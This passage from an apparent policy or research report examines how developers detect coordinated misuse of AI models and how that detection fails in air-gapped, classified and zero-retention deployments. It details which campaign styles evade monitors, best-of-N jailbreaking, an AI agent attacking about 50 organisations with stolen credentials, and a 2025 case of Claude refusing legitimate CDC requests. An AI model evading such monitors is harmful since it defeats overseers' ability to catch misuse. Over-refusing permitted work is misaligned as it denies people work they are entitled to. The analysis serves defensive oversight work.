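Campaigns that imitated ordinary use were harder to catch. The most robust monitor detected one type in 50–96% of the untouched weeks, depending on the setup, while the other two missed it every time. None of the three caught the best-hidden type in more than 4% of weeks. But hiding also made the answers less useful for training. A small model trained on answers from campaigns that escaped every monitor gained at most 42% as much skill as one trained on answers from a simple campaign. This result comes from one small model and one set of school mathematics problems, so it may not hold for the large companies that developers have accused.

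Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, a much larger share than a real service would probably have. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that could both detect campaigns and keep false alarms near the target. The worked example at the start of this section has a share of 2.5%, or 25 sites in 1,000. The next table gives results for one monitor as the population grew and the campaign stayed the same size.

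| Accounts | Colluding share | Campaigns detected | Campaigns detectable if someone named the 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The evidence in the 50 accounts was strong enough at every size, but the monitor stopped finding the right accounts. Even these figures are optimistic, because Khilar set the thresholds using the test data, which a developer could not do in practice. Another monitor found nearly all simple campaigns at every size under the same favourable conditions, but it raised false alarms 5% of the time with thresholds that a developer could set.

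In another 352 tests, Khilar divided the population into small groups with one colluding account each and ran the monitors on each group separately. Every monitor failed in every test. This setup resembles an operation with one account at each of many isolated sites.

A developer could avoid searching for accounts by testing all its traffic at once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares the embeddings of a batch of recent requests with those of past harmless requests. In batches of 1,500 requests, this method detected 100% of attacks when a quarter of the requests came from the attacker, 93.7% when a tenth did and 59.0% when a twentieth did. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. In a separate comparison with attackers at a twentieth of the traffic, detection increased from 1.2% in batches of 100 requests to 74.4% in batches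 of 1,500. The formula from the worked example predicts this pattern because, when the share of affected scores is fixed, the rise it calculates grows with the square root of the total number of scores.

The method did much worse on WildChat. Khilar found false alarms in 11.6% of harmless cases in the development weeks, against a target of 1%. Liu and colleagues had drawn their harmless test batches from the same collections as their reference data, but real users' interests change from week to week. Their method also needs clean reference data. When attackers' requests made up 5% of that data, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of harmless batches.

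### Ordinary users coordinate too

Khilar attributes most of these limits to the fact that ordinary users also act together. Students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and a company's software can send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group each week will always find one. To avoid constant alarms, it must flag that group only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless groups of past weeks.

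If some harmless groups behave exactly as a campaign would, this limit becomes a simple inequality. Let π be the share of ordinary weeks in which such a group appears. The monitor cannot distinguish those weeks from weeks with a real campaign, so it must raise alarms equally often in both. If it may raise alarms in no more than a share α of all ordinary weeks, then

detection rate ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and a harmless lookalike appears in one week out of ten, no monitor can detect the campaign more than 10% of the time, whatever algorithm it uses.

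Benchmarking is a realistic example of such a lookalike. Companies often send a model a standard set of test questions before deciding whether to buy access. When Khilar simulated customers doing this with a set of mathematics questions, one monitor flagged them in 87–88% of the untouched weeks, about as often as it caught real distillation campaigns. The monitor detects only that a group of accounts shares an unusual interest, so a person would have to find out why.

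Campaigns that relay requests from real users could be even harder to detect, because their requests may be indistinguishable from ordinary use. Moonshot's relay, described in the previous section, worked this way. Khilar did not simulate relays, but notes that details such as several users' sessions mixed in one account might still reveal them.

If a campaign differs even slightly from harmless groups, a developer can detect it eventually by accumulating evidence over several weeks. In the ideal case the average time is about

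ln(1/α) / D weeks

where D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign. If α is 1% and D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. If D falls to 0.1, it takes about 46, by which time the campaign may have collected everything it wanted.

The amount of harmless coordination also changes over time. One of Khilar's measures of how strongly ordinary accounts moved together was 1.14 times its chance level in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later ones. A developer therefore has to measure harmless coordination repeatedly on its own traffic. Basing a threshold on the chance level estimated by shuffling requests among accounts would be a mistake, because shuffling removes the harmless coordination that the threshold has to allow for.

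Social media researchers have run into the same problem. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in 4.5 million posts from the early months of the war. Three groups accounted for the widely shared misleading claims. Most of the others engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

A tightly connected group of accounts may not be coordinated. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined 26 known influence operations, looking separately at activities such as reposting and sharing links. They calculated when an operation should be detectable and then searched for it. In one version of the analysis, which allowed for each user's daily habits, they classified 51 of the resulting networks as too weak for any method to detect the operation reliably. A standard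 search still found a group that was significantly denser than chance in 47 of these networks, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

Their calculations also show why large populations are difficult. Suppose a program gives each pair of accounts a synchronization score that, for unrelated accounts, averages zero with a standard deviation of one. To find a small group of k accounts among n with a practical method, the average score within the group must exceed roughly

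√n / (k − 1)

For 25 accounts among 1,000, the practical threshold is about 1.3. Below about 0.55, no test is reliable, even with unlimited computing power. If the population grows to 10,000, the practical threshold rises to about 4.2, so the same 25 accounts would have to behave far more alike.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Monitors can compare the timing of requests as well as the requests themselves. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines when each account's requests start and its answers finish, because software that distributes work among accounts can leave a pattern in these times. The paper also quotes a developer that bans tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. On a large service, even that rate could mean many wrongful bans.

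In theory, combining independent types of evidence makes weak operations easier to find. Iannucci and colleagues show that with M equally informative types, the signal needed from each falls by a factor of √M, so four types would halve it. The improvement in their data was smaller. Pairs of accounts typically overlapped in only one or two of the seven types of activity studied, and different parts of an operation used different types. Every operation that was easy to detect from the combined evidence was already easy to detect from at least one type alone.

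Knowing from other records that some accounts were linked helped much more in Khilar's tests. Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 accounts whose requests were most similar to theirs. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96–100% of the campaign, although the monitors had difficulty detecting such small groups without this information. Khilar assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size. The expanded list had 65 accounts, so at least 15 belonged to innocent users, and an investigator would still need other evidence before banning anyone.

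## What a developer loses as a deployment becomes isolated

Khilar's search depended on 15 known accounts, which would normally come from billing, network or device records. A developer has no such records from an isolated deployment. Isolation can take away five abilities: linking accounts, seeing content, updating safeguards, suspending access and learning from cases.

To see content, a developer has to read prompts and outputs or run a classifier over them. Linking accounts is a separate ability, because engineers who visit five sites and read one suspicious request at each might never connect them. Updating safeguards means changing a classifier or the model itself after someone finds a way around the existing ones. Suspending access means closing an account or switching off the model. Learning from cases takes longest, because investigators have to study one operation, build a way to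 detect it and then look for the same behavior elsewhere.

A developer can lose some of these abilities and keep others. Under zero data retention, for example, it gives up stored text but keeps control of the model. Conversely, a customer could hand over its complete logs once a year but run the model on a network where the developer cannot change anything.

### What survives in exported logs

Suppose the five customers who received the password request run the model on air-gapped networks and give the developer their logs months later. The developer can then read the requests, but these sites never produced some of the evidence used to link accounts on hosted services.

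Payment records are the clearest example of what a developer loses. On a public service, two accounts may share a card. At an isolated site, the organisation pays one bill for everybody, so there are no individual payments to compare. The organisation also creates the accounts, so the developer loses registration details too.

Network addresses become useless or misleading. Computers on internal networks normally use private addresses, which come from a few ranges that any organisation may reuse. The address 10.0.0.15 may belong to a nurse's computer at one site and a printer at another. A program that treated matching addresses as evidence would link unrelated accounts.

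Timing is still useful evidence, but it is weaker. Clocks on a disconnected network can drift, so patterns measured in seconds may become less clear, though patterns in working hours or days of the week should remain. Comparisons with public events, such as the model release that MiniMax's traffic followed, also become harder because isolated sites receive new models on different dates.

Exported logs should still contain the wording of requests, the tools that users build and the targets they name, because these are in the text. But a customer may remove names and other sensitive details before exporting its logs, and targets are likely to be among the first details it removes.

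Khilar tested monitors under roughly the conditions that an investigator with only this evidence would face. None worked reliably when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population. Five colluding accounts among the thousands at five large organisations would be far below that share.

At an isolated site, the employer usually knows which person is behind each account. Public services often lack this evidence, and many of the accounts in distillation campaigns had only a disposable email address. Knowing who holds each account helps a site investigate its own staff, but it helps connect activity across sites only if the same person, such as a visiting contractor, has accounts at several of them and the exported logs keep the names.

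### Claude on classified Pentagon networks

Anthropic's chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025 and gets it through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners.

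Much of what is publicly known about this deployment comes from lawsuits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, partly because it feared Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts.

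According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with a federal appeals court in Washington, the company has no continuing access to Claude once the model supports military operations. It cannot operate classifiers or other monitors there, see directly how the Pentagon uses the model, enforce its usage policy, or turn the model off remotely.

Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. But Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Scores like those in the example of 1,000 sites may therefore already exist on the Pentagon's networks, but Anthropic cannot add them up or compare them with anyone else's.

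Updates are slow as well. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to alter its behavior. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only responds to feedback and requests. If someone found a way around the model's training, Anthropic could start on a fix only if the Pentagon reported the problem, and the fix would have to go through this whole process.

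Anthropic made these statements while defending itself, and they helped its case, since a supplier without access cannot sabotage a running system. But it also effectively admitted that it cannot enforce its own rules, which a company known for its emphasis on safety had little other reason to volunteer. The government accepted much of the account. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude after deployment, according to S&P Global. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, although it said an audit was under way. Its lawyers later wrote in the California case that the Pentagon's true concern was what Anthropic might put into future versions, not real-time access.

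The concession was partial. In the Washington case, a Pentagon official filed a declaration describing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and Anthropic denied that it could.

In August the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of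 War*.

The courts reached opposite results, but neither relied on a finding that Anthropic could control a running copy. Anthropic influences a model before delivery, when it can train the model to decline certain requests. This doesn't help with detection, because Anthropic will not find out who made a request or how many other people made it too.

Some information can still reach Anthropic through people. The Pentagon may give cleared Anthropic engineers supervised access to a deployed model. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic could not have discovered that use from prompts, so someone presumably mentioned it. The company told the Pentagon that it had no objection, but the Pentagon still cited the question as a reason for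 distrust. A developer that asks about suspected misuse at an isolated site may therefore put its contract at risk.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI tried to avoid these losses by keeping the model on infrastructure where it could run its own safeguards. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company provides its models for classified work only through the cloud, and it runs and updates the classifiers itself. It does not install models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part.

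OpenAI argues that this lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects the prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had only the Pentagon's contractual promise to respect its two prohibitions. OpenAI could also end its contract if the government broke the terms. Since it runs the safety systems, it probably has some technical means of restricting use before a contract dispute is resolved.

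It is less clear how well OpenAI can link accounts. The announcement leaves open whether the company stores prompts, and staff who read classified requests presumably cannot copy them into its ordinary records. A campaign with one account on the classified service and another on the public one might look like two separate cases, even though OpenAI runs classifiers on both. Secrecy rules would also slow learning, because a cleared researcher might recognise a new method of attack but be unable to describe it to colleagues who protect ordinary customers.

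Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his criticism is weak evidence about how the safeguards work. However, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own account.

The Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates," according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Fewer refusals don't have to mean less detection, because a classifier can record a suspicious request without blocking it, as Claude Gov's monitor does. Detection then depends mainly on who can read the record.

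### Gemini behind an air gap

Google's air-gapped product is unusual because Google runs Gemini, even though the machines are on the customer's isolated network. Under Google's service terms, customers can use the generative models in the product's main AI interface only through a service that Google operates. They get no license to the models and may not download any part of them. People working for Google can therefore presumably install a new safeguard or stop a model from inside the air gap, whereas in other isolated deployments the customer usually has to do this.

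Operating the service does not let Google's investigators see what all its customers are doing. These terms do not require anyone to send prompts, outputs or logs back to Google, and they treat the model's output as the customer's data. The main contract could add that requirement, and a customer could let the on-site operators read its logs. But an operator who noticed the password message at one site would still have nothing from the other four sites to compare it with.

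The terms require customers who run the software themselves to install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. This rule does not cover these Gemini models, because the customer cannot run them as its own software, and the terms set no similar deadline for Google's operators. A site's safeguards could therefore be much more than a month old. Even for the software that the rule does cover, Google would need the customer's word or some form of inspection to know whether the customer had installed the release.

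Incident reporting has a similar gap. Customers must promptly tell Google about unauthorised access to the software they run, and must also report security breaches in which Google's models are improperly accessed, lost or altered. These duties mainly protect the software and the model files. An employee who uses an authorised account to ask Gemini for password-stealing messages has not broken into either, so these clauses probably don't require the customer to report the misuse.

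Google can suspend a customer immediately for breaching the security rules, or if it suspects that the customer is extracting parts of a model, using its output to build a competing one or offering the service to children. The Chinese distillation campaigns would clearly fall under the ban on building competing models. But Anthropic discovered those campaigns from prompts, metadata and payments, and Google doesn't routinely receive any of these from an air-gapped site. Google therefore has few ways of coming to suspect such misuse there.

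The terms also cover customers who turn off or change the safety filters, or have Google do it, where the service permits this. Those customers are solely responsible for the resulting output. This rule assigns responsibility for the harm but doesn't help anyone detect it.

Pentagon users may have different terms. In April 2026, Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote that Google accepted that it could not veto uses of the model, Fortune (2026) reported.

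### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights lacks even the customer contracts that these three companies have. It has no customer to report an incident, and it cannot withhold updates from a user or decline to renew an agreement. If someone publishes a new way around the model's safeguards, the developer can release a better version, but people who want to misuse the old version have no reason to switch.

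A commercial air-gapped site can contain such a model too. Google's terms let customers load other companies' models onto the same machines, under those models' own licenses. Google accepts no liability for them, and its rules about protecting and reporting on Google models do not apply. Even the models Google has released openly fall outside its definition of a Google model. Two employees could therefore use the same hardware under very different rules.

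The table compares the four cases. The entries for OpenAI and Google follow their published terms, which may differ from what happens in practice.

| Ability | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Gemini behind an air gap | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See content | No | Through its classifiers and cleared staff | Not from outside the site | No |
| Link accounts | No | Perhaps within the classified service | Not across sites | No |
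| Update safeguards | Only with a new model that the Pentagon approves | Yes | Yes, through operators on site | Only for users who choose the new version |
| Suspend access | No, but it can refuse to supply the next model | Yes, probably | Yes, for certain breaches | No |
| Learn from cases | From the Pentagon's feedback | Yes, within the limits of secrecy | From reported security incidents | From public reports |

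### Who could misuse an isolated model

How much these losses matter depends on who might misuse the model. The next table gives a threat model for isolated deployments, which is a description of possible attackers, their access and their aims. It includes an estimate of how much a comparison between sites would help against each attacker.

| Attacker | Way in | Value of comparing sites |
|---|---|---|
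| Employee acting alone | Their own account | Low, unless people elsewhere are doing the same thing |
| Contractor working at several sites | An account at each site | High, because each site has only part of the evidence |
| Outsider with stolen access | A stolen password or an infected computer | High if the outsider attacks several sites |
| Thief who copies the model | The files or the hardware | Low once the copy has left the site |
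| The customer's own leadership | Full control of the site | Low, unless the developer gets records that the customer cannot edit |

Coordinated misuse in the strict sense appears mainly in the rows about contractors and stolen access. In the other rows, the developer mainly loses the ability to see content or suspend access, and better methods of linking accounts would not help much.

The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation needed thousands of accounts because Anthropic would have noticed and banned a few very busy ones. A customer with its own copy of the model behind an air gap could collect millions of answers through a single account, with no need for coordination, and the developer would have no traffic to examine.

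### The case for a small loss

Misuse is probably rarer at isolated sites than on a public service, because strangers cannot sign up. Contracts and background checks on staff should lower the rate further. How much they help depends on the customer, since a security clearance involves a much closer check than an ordinary job application.

Some isolated deployments have few users, but government systems can be very large. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, serves 3 million civilian and military personnel, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). It is not air-gapped, but it shows how many people can share one customer's system. If one in 100,000 GenAI.mil users misused the system in a given year, there would be 30 cases.

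An air gap also limits what a model can do. An AI agent on a disconnected network cannot scan a foreign company's computers or send messages to the public, so an operation such as GTG-1002 could not reach outside targets from there. The gap is less of an obstacle when the harmful product is information, such as a persuasive message or malicious code, because someone can take it out on paper, on a smuggled drive or in their head. The gap also does not protect other computers on the same isolated network, which may hold the organisation's most sensitive files.

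The site can also keep its own records. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini and tools for logging, monitoring and alerting among the air-gapped services that the Pentagon has provisionally authorised for classified work. If a site's security team reads these records carefully, it may catch an insider sooner than a distant developer would, because it knows what each employee's job requires.

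Finally, an attacker could use a downloadable model at home, where no developer would see the misuse either. Monitoring the isolated model would then move the misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. This is probably the best argument that the loss is small, at least for tasks that a downloadable model does well. The argument is weaker when the attacker needs a more capable model or when the isolated model has access to something valuable. For example, an employee who wants to find the most damaging documents in a confidential archive gains little from a model at home without access to the archive.

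### The case for a larger loss

Vetting and contracts work better against strangers than against people who already have access, some of whom work for many customers at once. Defense contractors, for instance, supply the US government with products that have Claude built in. If a dishonest engineer maintained such a product at 20 sites and made one suspicious request at each, every site would have only one odd request from a trusted person. The engineer's employer might be the only organisation able to connect the requests.

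The loss of learning makes this worse. Suppose an operation moves through 20 sites one after another, and each site has a 10% chance of noticing it. If the sites never communicate, the operation reaches all 20, and on average only two of them discover it. If the first discovery immediately warned everyone and ended the operation, it would reach about nine sites on average, because

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.8

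where each term is the chance that no earlier site has noticed. On a hosted service, the developer can provide this protection itself when it bans the accounts and looks for similar ones. The estimate is generous, because real warnings take time and attackers adapt to them. If the operation struck all 20 sites on the same day, a warning could not stop it, though it could still help the other 18 find out what had happened.

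If someone stole a copy of the model, a commercial deployment would become something like a downloadable one. To prevent this, Google's terms require customers to limit who can reach the model files, restrict external storage devices and track who has custody of the hardware. These rules also help a site notice a theft. Once a copy is out, neither the customer nor the developer will see how it is used, and deleting the original does not remove the copy.

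The hardest case is a customer whose leaders misuse the model themselves. Local logs offer little protection, because those leaders control the logs and the people who read them. The developer and the customer may also disagree about what counts as misuse, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic considers mass surveillance of Americans an unacceptable use of Claude, while the Pentagon insists that the law should be the only limit. According to Anthropic, the government has never said it intends to use Claude for that or the other purpose Anthropic prohibits. If the government did use Claude in these ways, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out.

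No public data show how often people misuse models at isolated sites, how many such sites exist, or how many contractors have accounts at several of them. Case reports from hosted services are a poor substitute because those services have different users and attract different attackers. The arguments on both sides are therefore about what could happen. Nobody can say how much vetting lowers the rate of misuse, or whether the remaining cases are more harmful.

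### Why customers accept the loss

Customers have good reasons besides secrecy to want isolation. An organisation that depends on a model for urgent work has to worry about what its supplier might do. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. At a February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

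Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the California decision on similar grounds, arguing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the majority in the Washington case agreed that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. The dissenting judge objected that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and that the law was aimed at deception.

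A customer can share this worry without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A remote switch meant to stop criminals could shut off a hospital's model by mistake, and a hacker who broke into the developer's systems might use it to cause harm. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. In an emergency, a public health agency might not be able to wait for a fix.

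Which abilities a developer loses depends on whether the customer fears the developer's control or fears disclosure. A customer that fears a shutdown has reason to deny the developer the power to suspend access or install updates without permission. It could still share some records, since reading a log does not let the developer switch off the model. A customer mainly concerned with secrecy could not let the developer read its prompts, but it could accept updates after testing them, because they carry information in rather than out. The Pentagon has both concerns, so it tests each new model before use and keeps the risk scores to itself.

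## Detection on logs the customer keeps

Banks, hospitals and law firms that use hosted models worry about disclosure too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system for such customers. The customer can store the logs, and the developer's software searches them for misuse, but the developer's staff can no longer read what the customer writes. The models still run on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, so these customers are far less isolated than an air-gapped site.

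### The dispute over 30 days of storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all prompts and outputs of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities, for example in cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, go so far beyond earlier ones that misuse would be more dangerous. The first were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements on every platform, according to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

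Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across several requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Detecting this requires comparing requests over time but not between customers, since all the variations could come from one account.

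Only a small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic could open a stored conversation, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. After 30 days Anthropic deleted the text, unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Many regulated customers still found the rule hard to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so an outside reviewer might have no right to read the flagged conversation.

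In an August risk report, Anthropic called its data-log requirement essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also predicted that customers would dislike the requirement and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. OpenAI did not adopt it, and on August 19 previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it said would let it serve its most advanced models without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

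Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. More than 100 customers had helped develop it, as had a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, so the work had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with no storage, so for some months it did not have the records it had just called essential for those customers. Its real-time classifiers still checked their traffic, but only one request at a time.

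Since the September change, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is therefore only partly right.

Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). The public beta is open only to organisations that Anthropic considers eligible. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it covered Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's platform to follow.

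### One request, step by step

Suppose someone at a bank sends Claude 300 variations of a request for help breaking into a database, spread over two weeks. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic and has turned on every part of the new system, each request goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check the exchange and may block it.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the bank controls. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
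3. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the bank's traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, among other serious misuse.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it from storage or has it sent to the program where the team already receives other alerts.
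5. The team opens the stored conversations, decides whether the alert is right and acts on it, for example by closing the employee's account.

The 300 variations would probably stand out at the third step, even if each had passed the first. The system should also catch larger operations that run through one customer. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next. Even with that many targets, one customer's logs would contain the whole attack if every request came from that customer.

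Slow operations are harder to detect because the logs may not go back far enough. Customers have to keep them for 30 days, according to Europa Press, but one campaign in the earlier calculation took about nine weeks to detect. Customers can apply their own retention policies, so some may keep logs for longer, but that helps the automated scan only if the software also searches the older records.

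Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A bank that chooses only its own storage and keys may therefore still have Anthropic's staff reviewing flagged conversations.

Anthropic's software has to decrypt the logs to search them. The bank can presumably cut off access by withdrawing its keys, but it relies on Anthropic's promise that only software reads the text while the search runs. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that sealed processors and remote checks of the code running on them could give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists problems that such designs still face, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

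### Amazon Bedrock and the other clouds

A bank that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock deals with AWS instead. AWS's *Data retention* describes four settings, ordered from the most restrictive to the most permissive:

- *none*: AWS stores nothing.
- *default*: AWS may store text if the model's own policy requires it.
- *aws_review*: AWS may also have its staff read the stored text, if the developer requires human review.
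- *provider_data_share*: an older setting that gives AWS permission to share text with the developer. AWS doesn't currently use this permission.

Each model has a minimum setting. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 it is *aws_review*, so Bedrock rejects the bank's request if its setting is *none*. Under *aws_review*, AWS keeps all the bank's traffic with these models for up to 30 days, scans it automatically and may have its staff review what a classifier flags. Anthropic receives none of the text. The fourth setting could let Anthropic see traffic again from customers who agree to it, but AWS would first have to start sharing that traffic with Anthropic.

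Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude without storage. It can therefore exempt a customer from AWS's monitoring, but it cannot read what AWS finds about the others. AWS promises not to share prompts and outputs, but does not state in its documentation whether it tells Anthropic when it suspends a customer for misusing Claude.

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days. Each password message in the hospital example scored too low for a flag, so AWS would not have it to compare with later messages, as it would under the rule for Claude.

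Customers who join Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through Bedrock or Google Cloud use a version that the cloud company runs, and all their data stays within that company's environment. AWS staff may review flagged traffic under the ordinary rule, but they cannot read these customers' conversations.

Google's ordinary rule for the Fable models resembles Amazon's. Customers have to turn on storage, and the text stays in Google Cloud. On Microsoft's platform, a customer with zero data retention has to open a separate subscription to use these models. Anthropic processes the data when customers use Claude through Microsoft, so it can probably see more of this traffic than of traffic on the other two clouds.

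Each company therefore sees only part of Claude's use. Suppose that, of the five customers who receive the password request, two use Anthropic's own platform, two use Bedrock and one uses Google Cloud. A monitor that pooled all five messages would give them a total score of 2.0, above the earlier example's threshold of 1.5 for a review. Separately, Anthropic and AWS would each get a total of 0.8 and Google would get 0.4, so none of them would start a review. This assumes that each company compares its own customers with one another, which may not be true.

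### OpenAI's version

Private Safety Processing is similar to Anthropic's system, but OpenAI also receives the category and severity of every alert. Only the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to take action against the customer, but its staff cannot read the conversation even then. A customer who appeals can choose to send the relevant text.

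An OpenAI executive gave Axios an example of what the system should find. Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither conversation proves much alone, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September, and its documentation now includes three arrangements for customers who would otherwise have zero data retention. In the first, the customer sets up its own storage and OpenAI's software searches it. In the second, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. In the third, which is for severe risks, OpenAI may store text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI can impose the second or third arrangement on a particular customer for particular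 models after giving written notice.

In the second arrangement, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. Sampling is a poor way to find rare coordination. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of unflagged requests, it would have only about an 8% chance of keeping at least two of the five password messages.

The table summarizes who holds what. The rows for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards assume that the customer uses all three options.

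| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Whose software scans it | Who outside the customer may read flagged text | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, bought directly | Customer | Anthropic's | Nobody | Customer; Anthropic's role is unclear |
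| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, ordinary rule | AWS | AWS's | AWS reviewers | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock | Customer | AWS's | Nobody | Customer; AWS's role is unclear |
| Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Customer | OpenAI's | Nobody, unless the customer shares it | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |

In August, before Anthropic changed its policy, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It may receive even less than OpenAI, because its announcement mentions alerts going only to the customer.

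### Whether anything crosses from one customer to another

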